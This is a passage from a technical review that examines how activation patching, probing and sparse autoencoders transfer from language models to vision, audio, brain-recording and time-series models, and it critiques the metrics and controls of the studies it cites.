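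State-space models such as Mamba make even this kind of matching harder. Leaving out some details, a Mamba layer updates its hidden state $s_t$ at each position as follows:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at position $t$, $y_t$ is what it reads out, and $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input. There are at least three candidate sites:

- **The residual stream between layers** corresponds directly to a transformer's.
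- **The output of a layer at one position** combines work that a transformer divides between attention and the feed-forward block.
- **The hidden state $s_t$** holds whatever the layer has kept from every position up to $t$. Patching it replaces all of that at once, and no single attention head's output at one position does the same job.

Before this update, Mamba also mixes each position with the few before it. Information about a name can therefore enter the hidden state a position or more after the name, so "patching at the name" means different things before and after the mixing step. Claims about how much of the answer the residual stream carries at a given position have a direct counterpart in Mamba, but claims about which attention head matters do not. Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

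### Reading the output

The three VLM studies all ask a model to choose between answers, but they score patches on different scales. For whole layers, Golovanevsky and colleagues report the rise in the correct answer's probability. The hallucination study reports the change in logit difference and, to select components, divides that change by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Lietzow and colleagues report the restored fraction and the share of answers that flip.

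The choice of examples also affects the metric. BLIP gave the exact expected word on 16.1% of SVO-Probes questions and LLaVA on 40.9%, with a wrong verb ending counted as an error. Golovanevsky and colleagues patched BLIP only on questions it got right, because a wrong answer leaves no correct one to restore. The BLIP results therefore describe about a sixth of the questions, quite possibly the easiest ones. Comparing two models is safer using only questions that both answer correctly.

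In the hallucination study, restoring the components of what it calls the grounding pathway raised the logit of the right answer relative to the wrong one on images the model described correctly, and lowered it on images where the model hallucinated. Much of this reversal follows from the metric, although the study treats it as an important sign of how hallucination works. When the model hallucinates, its clean run gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, while noise pushes its accuracy to chance. Restoring clean activations will then usually move the score towards the wrong answer, whatever the mechanism is. The lack of a consistent reversal in the other group of components, the hallucination pathway, is more informative.

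### Controls for sound and brain recordings

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* examines a decoder that produces a spectrogram, a map of sound energy by pitch and time, rather than choosing between answers. The decoder takes recordings from electrodes in one person's brain and has a convolutional layer followed by a recurrent network. The main metric is the correlation between the predicted and true spectrograms, which was 0.752 for vocalised speech and 0.725 for imagined speech.

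Replacing a whole layer's activations in an imagined run with those from a vocalised run raised the correlation to 0.954. Patching imagined activations into a vocalised run lowered it to 0.177. The paper concludes that vocalised activations are sufficient and necessary for good decoding.

These patches can't show that. Everything after the patched layer depends only on that layer's output, so replacing all of it removes any influence of the recipient's own recording. The score should then equal the donor's, which is 0.752 for the first patch and 0.725 for the second. The reported values are 0.954 and 0.177, so the patched and unpatched runs must also have differed in something else, such as the decoder, the recordings or the scoring.

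The matched controls are more useful. In one test, the researchers took 16 of the 64 convolutional channels from the vocalised recording of the right sentence and filled the other 48 from a different vocalised recording. They did the same with a random block of 16 channels, and repeated the comparison for a quarter of the recurrent network's time steps.

| Patch | Selected region | Random region |
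|---|---|---|
| Vocalised into imagined, channels | 0.666 | 0.564 |
| Vocalised into imagined, time steps | 0.462 | 0.398 |
| Imagined into vocalised, channels | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Imagined into vocalised, time steps | 0.456 | 0.460 |

The selected channels carry somewhat more information about the sentence than random ones, but only when the donor is vocalised speech. Random channels already give 0.564, so zero is the wrong baseline for this metric. Because the filler comes from another donor, the recipient's recording still has no influence on the output. The test therefore shows where the vocalised activations carry information, but not that an imagined run could use it. The study comes closer to testing use when it patches a group of neurons and leaves the rest of the recipient's run in place. In that test, the correlation first rose and then fell as the group grew.

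Audio-language models, which take sound and text and answer in text, allow a corruption much closer to a word swap. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) used recordings in which a speaker says the same words in different emotional tones. In four models, they replaced the activation at the answer position with one from a recording in the opposite tone, such as happy for sad. They patched in both directions for two pairs of emotions, which gave 16 average shifts in the log-odds of the answer words. All 16 had the predicted sign, and they ranged from about 0.4 in the weakest model, Phi-4-multimodal, to 5.2 in the strongest case.

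The shifts in the two directions were also about equal in size, which rules out a patch that pushes every answer the same way. But the choice of layer made success likely, because Peng and Nuchged patched the layer where applying the model's own output weights to the activation best identified the emotion. If an activation already favours the word "angry", moving it into another run will probably make "angry" more likely there. For one model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, the best layer for identifying four emotions in these recordings was the last of 32, and a patch there would copy the donor's answer. The experiment is good evidence that the late activation influences the answer, but weaker evidence about how the model gets from tone of voice to emotion.

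A donor with the same emotion would make a good control, as a similar donor did for the arithmetic heads Quirke studied. It would show how far the answer moves when the recording changes but the emotion doesn't. A related experiment suggests the effect is fairly unselective. When Peng and Nuchged added an "angry" direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry clips scored as angry rose from 37% to 100%. When they added it strongly enough, some clips of the opposite class were also scored as angry. They describe the result as a bias towards one answer and don't claim to have recovered the correct one.

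### What patching one site at a time can miss

All these choices concern a single patch. Researchers face another difficulty when they combine single-site results into an account of a mechanism, because patching each site alone misses some interactions between sites. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which interactions these are.

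Suppose site A feeds site B, and a single number describes each site's output, $a$ for A and $b$ for B. Both numbers are 0 in the clean run, and the link between the sites makes $b$ equal to $a$. Under one hypothesis, the model's output is $a + b$, and under another it is $a + b + a(b - a)$.

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A, and B recomputes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
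| Patch B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch both | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The hypotheses predict the same result for every single-site patch, whatever values the patch uses, but their predictions can differ when the researcher patches both sites. The extra term is zero whenever A has its clean value or B has the value that A gives it, and every single-site patch meets one of these conditions.

More generally, let $a_0$ be A's clean value and $e(a)$ the value that B takes when A is $a$. The hidden term is then

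$$(a - a_0)(b - e(a)).$$

For an affine link, where $e(a) = ma + c$, this is a polynomial of degree 2. A normalisation step, which rescales activations to a standard size, gives a curve with a square root in it:

$$e(a) = \beta + \frac{\omega a}{\sqrt{\kappa a^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

If we set $b = e(a)$, move $\beta$ to the other side and square, the root disappears and we get $(b-\beta)^2(\kappa a^2 + \epsilon) = \omega^2 a^2$, which has degree 4. The factor $(a - a_0)$ adds one more degree, so the lowest-degree polynomial that can go undetected has degree 5. Kadu and colleagues prove that no polynomial of any degree can go undetected for the softmax in attention or for the gates in some newer architectures.

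That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because single-site patching can't detect the term $(a - a_0)(b - e(a))$ for any kind of link. With a softmax, the term is no longer a polynomial, so it falls outside the set of hypotheses under consideration. Kadu and colleagues say that what an experiment can miss depends on that set and on the numbers chosen to describe each site.

The problem grows with the number of sites. A cubic polynomial in two variables, one per site, has 10 coefficients. Single-site patching through an affine link determines only 7 combinations of them, which leaves 30% of the degrees of freedom undetermined. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and patching determines 16 combinations, which leaves 71.4% undetermined.

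These results describe idealised links. To study trained models, Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention blocks. The recorded values scatter around any simple curve, so no cubic term was completely invisible. But the term that the link predicts was usually very faint. In 171 of the runs, its mean square was over ten times as large when they patched both sites together as when they patched one at a time. In 180 runs, this increase was larger than for 95% of randomly chosen cubic terms.

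The authors chose the analysis after inspecting these runs, which share prompts and tasks. They also reduced each site's output from a long vector to a single number. The figures measure how visible such an interaction would be if it existed, and don't show that the models contain one.

To look for one directly, a researcher needs four measurements. With $Y(u,v)$ for the output when A is set to $u$ and B to $v$, and 0 for a site's clean output, the test is

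$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0).$$

If the two effects add, $T$ is zero. In the example, with $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, $T$ is 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0 under the first hypothesis and 7 − (−2) − 3 + 0 = 6 under the second.

Kadu and colleagues ran this on two groups of heads from the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. In the typical run, $T$ averaged 2.62% of the second head's usual effect, with a maximum of 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts stayed within both size limits for all 8 sentence templates. The comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of the control values were too close to rounding error, so they call the whole result exploratory. It suggests that the effects of these heads nearly add when both outputs are fixed, but it doesn't show whether the first head changes what the second one writes.

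The kind of link matters when comparing domains because it determines which rival explanations a single-site experiment rules out. The same patches could rule out different explanations in a transformer than in a state-space model. Of the links Kadu and colleagues analyse, gated linear attention is the closest to Mamba's update, but they didn't test Mamba, and all their measurements come from language models.

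Some evidence from VLMs suggests that single-site effects aren't additive. When the hallucination study restored a whole group of components together, the joint effect was on average only 32% of the summed sizes of the individual effects. The study attributes this low ratio to redundancy, with several components carrying copies of the same evidence. A chain of components would also give a low ratio. If A influences the answer only through B, restoring A, restoring B and restoring both might each raise the score by 1. The ratio is then one half, though neither component is a copy of the other. Individual effects with opposite signs also lower the ratio, because they cancel in the joint effect while their sizes still add up. The four-point test would help separate these cases.

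### One task in two modalities

Comparing two kinds of input within one model is better controlled, because the weights and output vocabulary stay the same. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave two audio-language models, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, the same statements as text and as synthetic speech. In a typical example, the statement is that closed stations appear in a normal font, the corrupted version replaces "closed" with "open", and the question is which stations appear in that font. The procedure follows the one Nikankin and colleagues (2025) used in *Same Task, Different Circuits* to separate image and text circuits in vision-language models.

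Cho and colleagues estimated patching effects from gradients and found one circuit for written statements and another for spoken ones. They kept the smallest circuits that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour, which took 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, so they corrected the overlap (the Jaccard index) as follows:

$$\frac{\text{overlap} - \text{chance overlap}}{1 - \text{chance overlap}}.$$

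Two random circuits that each contain 20% of the components will share about 4% of all components and together cover about 36%, so their chance overlap is 0.11. Correcting for chance would reduce an observed overlap of 0.60 to 0.55.

The written and spoken circuits in Qwen2-Audio barely overlapped where the model reads the statement (about 0.01), while in Ultravox the overlap there was above 0.40. In both models, the overlap was higher where they read the question (0.54 to 0.68) and where they produce the answer (0.66 to 0.89).

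Cho and colleagues then swapped parts of the two circuits. The models performed nearly as well as before with the question or answer parts swapped, but performance fell almost to chance when the Cho team swapped the statement parts. The statement parts aren't interchangeable even in Ultravox, where they share many components, which is a good reason not to rely on overlap alone.

The exchange is stronger evidence of shared processing than any comparison of scores between separate models. But it's unclear how specific the sharing is to the task, because the model gets the same question in both versions. The shared components may do general work, such as reading a question and choosing between A and B. Correcting for random circuits doesn't rule this out, but comparing with circuits for other tasks, as Li and Subramani do, could.

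Another design keeps the method fixed and changes only how the model learned a word. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught two sizes of Qwen3-VL a new singular noun and its plural. In one condition, the model saw pictures of one or several invented creatures, with captions that didn't indicate number. In the other, it saw only sentences, whose grammar did indicate number. They trained only the vectors for the new words. After training, the models chose the right verb form more often than chance in both conditions, though less often than for real nouns.

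Before teaching the model the new nouns, Studdiford and Misra fitted four interventions on sentences with real nouns. One patched the most important activations, as measured by gradients, and the others changed the activations along a direction related to number. All four generally still moved the model towards the other verb form when the subject was a new noun. How the model had learned the noun made no significant difference (an estimate of −0.068 in log-odds, with p = 0.65), and they conclude that the model treats both kinds of noun the same way.

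That conclusion needs an equivalence test. If the errors are roughly normal, these two numbers imply a 90% interval from about −0.31 to 0.18. The result would count as equivalence with bounds of ±0.35 but not ±0.2, and the study sets no bounds. The models also differed visibly in what they had learned. The vectors of nouns learned from pictures had moved about twice as far along the direction that separates singular from plural as those learned from sentences.

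The design removes most of the problems with corruption, site and metric by testing only on text, with identical sentences and interventions in both conditions. Images helped train the new vectors, but no intervention acted on an activation that the model had computed from an image.

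## Carrying probes to a new domain

Probing doesn't require corrupting the input, so it avoids one of the hardest choices in activation patching. A researcher who moves a probe to a new domain still has to decide which activations to read, how to combine them, how flexible to make the probe, and what baseline to compare its score with.

In text, it is often easy to choose where to read the activation. To test whether a model registers a verb's tense, a researcher can read the activation at the verb. The audio models below turn a ten-second clip into a spectrogram and cut it into 512 patches (64 time steps by 8 frequency bands). A dog's bark may fill only a few patches, but the label "dog" applies to the whole clip, so no single patch corresponds to it. The researcher can read the summary token (the CLS token in Huang and Chang's vision transformer), which gathers information from the whole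 input, or pool the patches.

### Pooling can change which model looks best

In *Unmute the Patch Tokens*, Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice matters on 13 datasets. They froze six audio encoders, which are models that turn sound into activations for other uses, and compared eleven ways of reading the last layer. All six encoders had learned without labels, mainly by predicting hidden parts of their input.

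The simplest was a linear probe on the summary token. The one that won most often, a prototype probe, reads every patch. It learns a set of reference vectors $p_j$, usually 20 per class, and finds the patch that best matches each one:

$$s_j = \max_{t,f} \frac{p_j^\top z_{t,f}}{\|p_j\|\,\|z_{t,f}\|}.$$

Here $z_{t,f}$ is the activation of the patch at time $t$ and frequency $f$. A linear classifier then predicts the labels from the scores $s_j$. One patch containing a bark can therefore determine the prediction, even if the other 511 contain traffic.

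The table gives mean average precision, averaged over five datasets of general sounds. The score reaches 100 when, for each sound, the probe ranks every clip that contains it above every clip that doesn't. The middle column gives the scores of a small neural network that reads the summary token.

| Encoder | Summary token, linear | Summary token, small network | All patches, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
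| BEATs | 61.2 (1st) | 63.2 (1st) | 70.7 (1st) |
| ASiT | 55.4 (2nd) | 56.6 (4th) | 61.3 (6th) |
| EAT | 54.7 (3rd) | 59.9 (2nd) | 70.2 (3rd) |
| SSLAM | 53.9 (4th) | 59.2 (3rd) | 70.3 (2nd) |
| Dasheng | 52.8 (5th) | 52.5 (5th) | 68.2 (4th) |
| Audio-MAE | 40.6 (6th) | 42.0 (6th) | 64.5 (5th) |

ASiT drops from second place to last, but BEATs comes first both times. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is 0.37, whereas a full inversion would give −1, so Rauch and colleagues overstate the change when they call the ranking "completely inverted". Without ASiT, the only change would be that EAT and SSLAM swap places, and their prototype scores are less than 0.1 apart.

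The uneven gains are a bigger problem for comparisons. Switching from the linear probe to prototypes adds 14.4 points on average, but the gain is 5.8 for ASiT and 23.9 for Audio-MAE. If every encoder had gained 14.4 points, the linear scores would have given the correct ranking and the correct gaps between encoders. In psychometric terms, each encoder has its own intercept, so no single correction makes the raw scores comparable.

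Most of the gain seems to come from reading the patches, because a more flexible probe on the summary token adds only 2.5 points on average. But the prototype probe also has a different form and more parameters than the linear one, so the table doesn't isolate pooling. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AudioMosaic*, kept the probe linear and gave it the plain average of the last layer's activations. Four of their encoders are also in the earlier benchmark, and both studies used AudioSet-20K, a collection of labelled clips:

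| Encoder | Linear probe on summary token | Linear probe on average |
|---|---|---|
| BEATs | 24.7 | 8.2 |
| EAT | 17.3 | 12.5 |
| SSLAM | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| Audio-MAE | 8.4 | 18.3 |

The second column ranks the four models in the reverse order of the first, although EAT and SSLAM are nearly tied in the first. Pooling may not be the only cause, because the two studies also trained their probes differently. But a general difference in training should move all four scores in the same direction, and BEATs loses 16.5 points while Audio-MAE gains 9.9.

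The choice of layer has a similar effect. When Huang and colleagues probed each layer separately, BEATs, EAT and SSLAM did best between layers 5 and 8 and dropped sharply by the last layer, whereas Audio-MAE improved steadily with depth. Comparing the models only at their last layers therefore favours Audio-MAE.

The prototype probe isn't always better either. Rauch and colleagues found that it beat the linear probe by 13.9 points with SSLAM on AudioSet-20K. But with a version of SSLAM further trained on AudioSet labels, the linear probe scored 45.7 and the prototype probe 43.7. Both versions have the same architecture, so the extra training alone caused the reversal.

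Rauch and colleagues suspected that a single vector struggles to describe several overlapping sounds, but this can't fully explain the gap, which is also large when there is only one sound. On recordings of single spoken words, accuracy with Audio-MAE was 12.4% from the summary token and 79.5% from prototypes. Another possible explanation is that training on hidden patches does little to make a model put information in its summary token. That fits Audio-MAE, but BEATs' summary token also had no training objective and gave the best scores of the six.

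### The same problem in image models

Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, found a similar shift in image models. Their attentive probe learns 32 sets of weights over the patches, takes a weighted average with each, and passes the results to a linear classifier. They compared it with linear probing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

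| Model | How it learned | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (base size) | Filling in hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| BYOL | Matching two views of one picture | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| CAPI | Predicting hidden patches' activations | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| CLIP | Matching pictures to captions | 82.3% | 83.4% |

With the attentive probe, MAE overtakes BYOL by 0.5 points and CAPI overtakes CLIP by 0.2. These reversals are weak evidence about which learning method is better, because the leads are small and BYOL is a convolutional network while MAE is a transformer. The spread of the gains is more informative, ranging from 0.4 points for DINOv3 to 24.3 for DiT, a model built to generate images. Within the MAE family, the gain shrinks from 17.2 points for the smallest model to 3.3 for the largest, so the bias depends on size as well as training.

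Even the linear scores don't all measure the same thing. DiT has no summary token, so Psomas and colleagues averaged its patches. Comparing DiT's 32.7% with MAE's 67.7% therefore involves different readout methods as well as different models.

Training a model to predict hidden patches may also leave a lot of information about position in its activations. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026), Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues looked for directions in activation space that respond the same way to photographs and to synthetic noise. In every model they tested that was trained to predict hidden patches, the strongest such directions separated left from right and top from bottom. DINO and DeiT3, which were trained in other ways, didn't show this pattern.

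Position signals probably don't explain low scores from averaged patches. Every image has the same set of positions, so a signal that depends only on position averages to a constant, which a linear probe can cancel with its offset. Position matters more for probes that read single patches. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, so a probe could label patches as sky from their position alone. Training a second probe on position alone is a simple check for this.

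### Probe strength and control tasks

A flexible probe can recover information that a linear one misses, but it can also learn the task for itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to tell the two apart. They gave each word type a fixed random label, so that "dog" might always be in class 3 and "run" always in class 1. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

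Suppose a linear probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy and gets 70% on the control, while a larger probe gets 96% and 90%. The linear probe's selectivity is 25 points and the larger probe's is 6. The larger probe's extra percentage point of accuracy is poor evidence about the model, because the probe can memorise so much on its own.

This control depends on words recurring. Patches of a photograph or stretches of sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so there is no type to attach a label to. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) instead drew a separate random label for every token. A probe can't learn anything from such labels that applies to new tokens, so with four classes its accuracy stayed at about 25.3% regardless of its input. Subtracting that constant barely changed the gain they were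 measuring, which was 26.71 points in raw accuracy and 26.70 in selectivity.

Random labels of this kind check for some faults in the procedure, but not for a probe that is too flexible, as Kim and Kim point out. They also miss overlap between training and test data, a common problem in time series. Kim and Kim start each input window one time step after the last and split the tokens at random into training and test sets, so the same 16 readings can appear in both, apart from small differences in scaling. The random labels can't reveal this overlap because each copy gets its own label. The overlap probably matters little for a linear probe with few parameters, but a flexible probe could benefit from it. Splitting by date would avoid the problem. Grouping similar patches into clusters and giving each cluster one random label would come closer to the original purpose of control tasks.

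Researchers now have other ways to limit or check a probe's contribution. Kim and Kim restrict the probe to the kind of function the model's output layer uses, and subtract the probe's accuracy at the previous point in the network. The audio and image benchmarks compare several probes on the same frozen activations.

That comparison can change conclusions about where information appears in a network. In the base-size MAE, linear probing accuracy rises from 45.8% at layer 6 to 67.7% at layer 12, which suggests that much of the information about an image's category appears in later layers. The attentive probe already reaches 69.6% at layer 6 and 75.6% at layer 12. If a text model were probed one way and an image model the other, they could seem to form categories at different depths only because the probes differ.

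### When the tokens themselves change

Kim and Kim's main question was which part of a transformer layer makes properties of a time series readable, attention or the feed-forward block. They trained five models on eight datasets, including records of electricity use, weather and road traffic, and designed 15 probing tasks. Their main results use three tasks, each of which sorts tokens into four equal groups:

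- **Volatility:** the variance of the readings in the token.
- **Difference energy:** the average squared step from one reading to the next.
- **Spectral entropy:** how evenly the signal's power is spread over frequencies.

A linear probe can't compute these properties from the raw readings. For example, the two-point patches (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same variance, but a linear probe with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ gives the first $w_1 - w_2$ and the second $w_2 - w_1$. One score is the negative of the other, so the probe can't score both patches higher than the flat patch (0, 0). The models' first activations are linear functions of the readings, so a later part of the network has to make the variance readable.

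Kim and Kim credit each part of a layer with the accuracy it adds:

$$\Delta_{\text{attn}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{after attention}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{FFN}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{after feed-forward}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{after attention}}.$$

On one electricity dataset, for example, accuracy on volatility in a model called PatchTST went from 38.9% to 49.2% after attention and 83.7% after the feed-forward block. Attention therefore gets 10.3 points and the feed-forward block 34.5. Averaged over the three tasks and eight datasets, the gains in the first layer were:

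| Model | One token holds | Attention's gain | Feed-forward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 16 readings | 6.4 | 20.4 |
| PatchTST with one-point tokens | 1 reading | 10.9 | 2.3 |
| iTransformer | A variable's whole input series | 13.8 | 5.5 |

In the standard PatchTST, the feed-forward gain is 3.2 times the attention gain. In iTransformer, where each token is a whole variable, the attention gain is 2.5 times the feed-forward gain. The other two models are a PatchTST without attention, where the feed-forward block alone achieves the full gain, and CATS, where information from the input can reach the forecast only through attention.

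PatchTST with one-point tokens differs from the standard version only in how it divides the series into tokens, but this difference nearly removes the feed-forward gain. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, and a single reading has no variance, so attention has to bring in other readings first. With two readings per token, the feed-forward gain returned to between 13.0 and 31.4 points on the four datasets tested.

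Moving from one-point to two-point tokens also changes the tasks, though. With one-point tokens, the labels still describe 16 readings, and the probe receives the average of 16 activations. With two-point tokens, the labels describe only the two readings in the token. Their variance is $(x_2 - x_1)^2/4$ and their squared step is $(x_2 - x_1)^2$. These two quantities always rank tokens in the same order, so volatility and difference energy become the same task. The experiment is good evidence that the feed-forward block computes properties of its own token once the token has enough points, but it doesn't show how the readability of one fixed property changes with token size. Kim and Kim leave that test to future work.

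### Why the study compares ratios

Kim and Kim compare absolute accuracies only within the PatchTST family, whose tasks describe 16-point stretches. In iTransformer, "volatility" is the variance of a variable's whole 96-reading input series, while in CATS it is the variance of a future stretch the model has not yet forecast, so an accuracy of 60% would mean something different in each. For iTransformer, Kim and Kim therefore compare the ratio of the two gains.

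The factor model shows when this works. Suppose accuracy in each model is $\tau + \lambda\eta$, where $\eta$ is how readable the property is, and call its values before attention, after attention and after the feed-forward block $\eta_0$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{FFN}}}{\Delta_{\text{attn}}} = \frac{\lambda(\eta_2 - \eta_1)}{\lambda(\eta_1 - \eta_0)} = \frac{\eta_2 - \eta_1}{\eta_1 - \eta_0}.$$

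Subtracting removes the intercept and dividing removes the loading, so the ratio can be compared across models even if they have different zeros and units.

This fails when accuracy doesn't rise linearly with readability, as happens near the top of the scale. Kim and Kim left out a solar power dataset partly for this reason. Over half of its patches are flat, mostly because they cover nighttime, and a linear probe on the first activations already reached 86.1% accuracy on volatility. Attention added 6.7 points and the feed-forward block 4.2, whereas the feed-forward block usually adds more in PatchTST. The ratio is also useless when attention's gain is close to zero, as it was on four of the eight main datasets.

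A ratio also can't correct for tasks that favour one component. iTransformer removes each series' mean and standard deviation, but the labels come from the series before this rescaling. A token therefore lacks information that its own label depends on, and only attention can bring in clues from other tokens. Kim and Kim acknowledge that this may account for part of attention's gain, so the iTransformer result is weaker evidence about the architecture than the PatchTST result.

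Both results also depend on the probe being linear. Kim and Kim repeated the PatchTST analysis on four datasets with a small neural network as the probe. It scored 91–99% on the three tasks from the first activations, and the feed-forward block never raised its score by more than 0.5 points. The information was already there, and the feed-forward block only made it accessible to a linear probe. Kim and Kim justify using a linear probe on the grounds that PatchTST's own forecasting layer is linear. This is a good reason because it ties the probe's strength to something in the model, but it applies less well to the first layer, whose output also passes through later nonlinear layers.

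### Readable information that doesn't affect the output

Kim and Kim also switched off components in trained models and measured how much worse the forecasts became. In PatchTST with one-point tokens, attention had the larger probing gain, but the forecasts depended more on the feed-forward block. On one dataset, removing the feed-forward block raised the error by 41.4%, while removing attention raised it by 5.8%. On another dataset, attention in the standard PatchTST added only 0.2 points in probing, yet removing it raised the error by 11.4%. Some of the added error may come from giving later layers inputs unlike those in training, since a PatchTST trained without attention forecast nearly as well as the full model. Either way, the probing gains didn't predict which components the trained model depended on.

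The same mismatch appeared in the vision transformer that Huang and Chang trained to count shapes. A probe could read the count from the summary token several layers earlier than the first layer where patching that token changed the answer. In the final layers, a probe could also read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but patching them there had no effect.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to the summary token after the middle layers. If so, later layers read the objects in the recipient's image and overwrite the patched count with the count from that image. The lack of an effect then shows that the count stored in the summary token isn't enough to determine the answer at that depth, though the model may still use it.

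The probe's poor results on object patches in the middle layers may partly reflect too little training data, since it was trained on only one randomly chosen object token from each of 750 images, and each activation has 768 numbers. Further patching also suggests that these tokens carry only a rough count. In a picture of one rectangle and two squares, Huang and Chang removed the squares and then restored the rectangle's original activation. The answer rose from 1 to 2 in two of the middle layers, but never to 3. These results come from one trained model and 20 pairs of simple images, so they show that what a probe can read from an activation can differ from what the model uses, but not how often this happens.

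A probe score is evidence of what that kind of probe can read, not of what the model uses. Shifting an activation along the direction a probe has found may not change the output. The same caution applies to probes that read plans from game-playing agents. A low score can result from too few examples, the wrong tokens, or too simple a probe. A higher score for one model than another shows that the information is more readable in the first only if the probe works equally well on both models.

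### Comparing probe scores across domains

A comparison between a text model and an image model could go as follows:

1. **Fix the readable unit.** Choose something that exists in both domains, such as one object in a scene. In text, this is the words that name the object, and in a picture, the patches it covers. Define the labels the same way in both.
2. **Vary the pooling.** Read the unit as a plain average and with learned weights, and add the summary token if both models have one. Do this at several layers.
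3. **Vary the probe's strength.** Use at least a linear probe and a small neural network, with the same number of examples and the same effort spent on tuning. Keep overlapping or near-identical inputs on the same side of the split between training and test data.
4. **Run the baselines in each domain.** These include shuffled labels, an untrained copy of the model, the model's first activations and, for images, a probe that sees only position.
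5. **Report every combination.** State which rankings hold throughout and how much each model's score moves. If a ranking changes, limit the claim to the setting that produced it.
6. **Intervene before claiming use.** Patch the same unit at the same layer, with the controls that patching needs.

The audio results show how much the fifth step can remove. In 10 of the 15 pairs formed by the six encoders, the same encoder scores higher in all three columns of the first table. Huang and colleagues' average-pooled probe covers five of those 10 pairs, and on AudioSet-20K the ranking is reversed in all five.

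## Carrying sparse dictionary features to a new domain

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, whereas a probe can only find a property that the researcher thought to label. This makes sparse autoencoders attractive for models of sound or sensor readings, where nobody has a list of properties to look for. But the method relies on assumptions about how activations are built, and training produces a dictionary even when those assumptions are false.

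### What an SAE assumes

An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few dictionary entries. This assumes that a feature is a single direction, that few features are active at once, and usually that features outnumber the activation's dimensions.

Cyclical properties break the first assumption. In a model of electricity use, 23:00 and 01:00 should have similar activations, so the hours of the day probably form a circle, which takes two directions to represent. An SAE can reconstruct a circle only by covering it with several entries, so one property will look like many. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes methods that model such subspaces and curved surfaces instead of single directions. Before training an SAE, a researcher can check for this problem by averaging the activations for each value of a few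 known properties and seeing whether the averages lie on a line.

Sparsity is plausible for text, since most concepts, such as dolphins, are absent from most sentences, but it is less obvious in other domains. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, point out that a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. One check is to train SAEs at several levels of sparsity on the real activations and on random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and variance, as Heap and colleagues did with word vectors. If the real activations aren't easier to reconstruct from a few dictionary entries, they have little sparse structure. The check would be stricter if the random vectors also matched the correlations between dimensions.

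An SAE can miss most of the true features if its sparsity is set wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of entries per input, recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 entries and 23.4% when it kept 50. A sparsity setting that worked on text may therefore fail on sound, even if the sound model has equally clean features.

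To test the third assumption, the researcher can train some dictionaries with fewer entries than the activation has dimensions and some with more, then run the model with each dictionary's reconstructions in place of the original activations. If the extra entries don't improve the model's output, the test gives no evidence that the model needs more features than dimensions.

### A forecasting model that may not need superposition

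Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, ran this last test on PatchTST, the time-series transformer that Kim and Kim also studied. Yıldırım used a one-layer version, which forecast almost as well as the published three-layer model on weather and electricity data but noticeably worse on road traffic. The SAEs took as input the feed-forward block's activations just after its nonlinear function, and had half, one or four times as many entries as the block has neurons. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but making the dictionary eight times as large changed the effect on forecast error by only 0.214 percentage points on average across eight datasets and four forecasting horizons.

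That is reasonable evidence that a small dictionary is enough for this block. The result would be easier to compare with those from language models if the errors were on the usual scale, which divides the damage done by the reconstruction by the damage done by deleting the activations. A small raw change can also mean that the forecasts depend little on the block. Yıldırım set the activations to zero to check that the model uses them, but didn't scale the 0.214 figure by the result.

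The other two tests are weaker. Yıldırım made the ten most active features five times stronger, which moved the forecasts by 0.031 on average, in units of the standardised data. The largest shift was 0.061, on electricity data, which is nearly a quarter of the model's average error there (0.262). Whether these shifts are "minimal", as the abstract says, depends on how far an equally large change in a random direction would move the forecast. The abstract also says that large portions of the dictionaries are inactive, but more than half of the entries were inactive in only three of the 32 settings, all on traffic data. In the other 29, at most 7% were inactive. Yıldırım responds that the active entries may help reconstruction without affecting the forecast.

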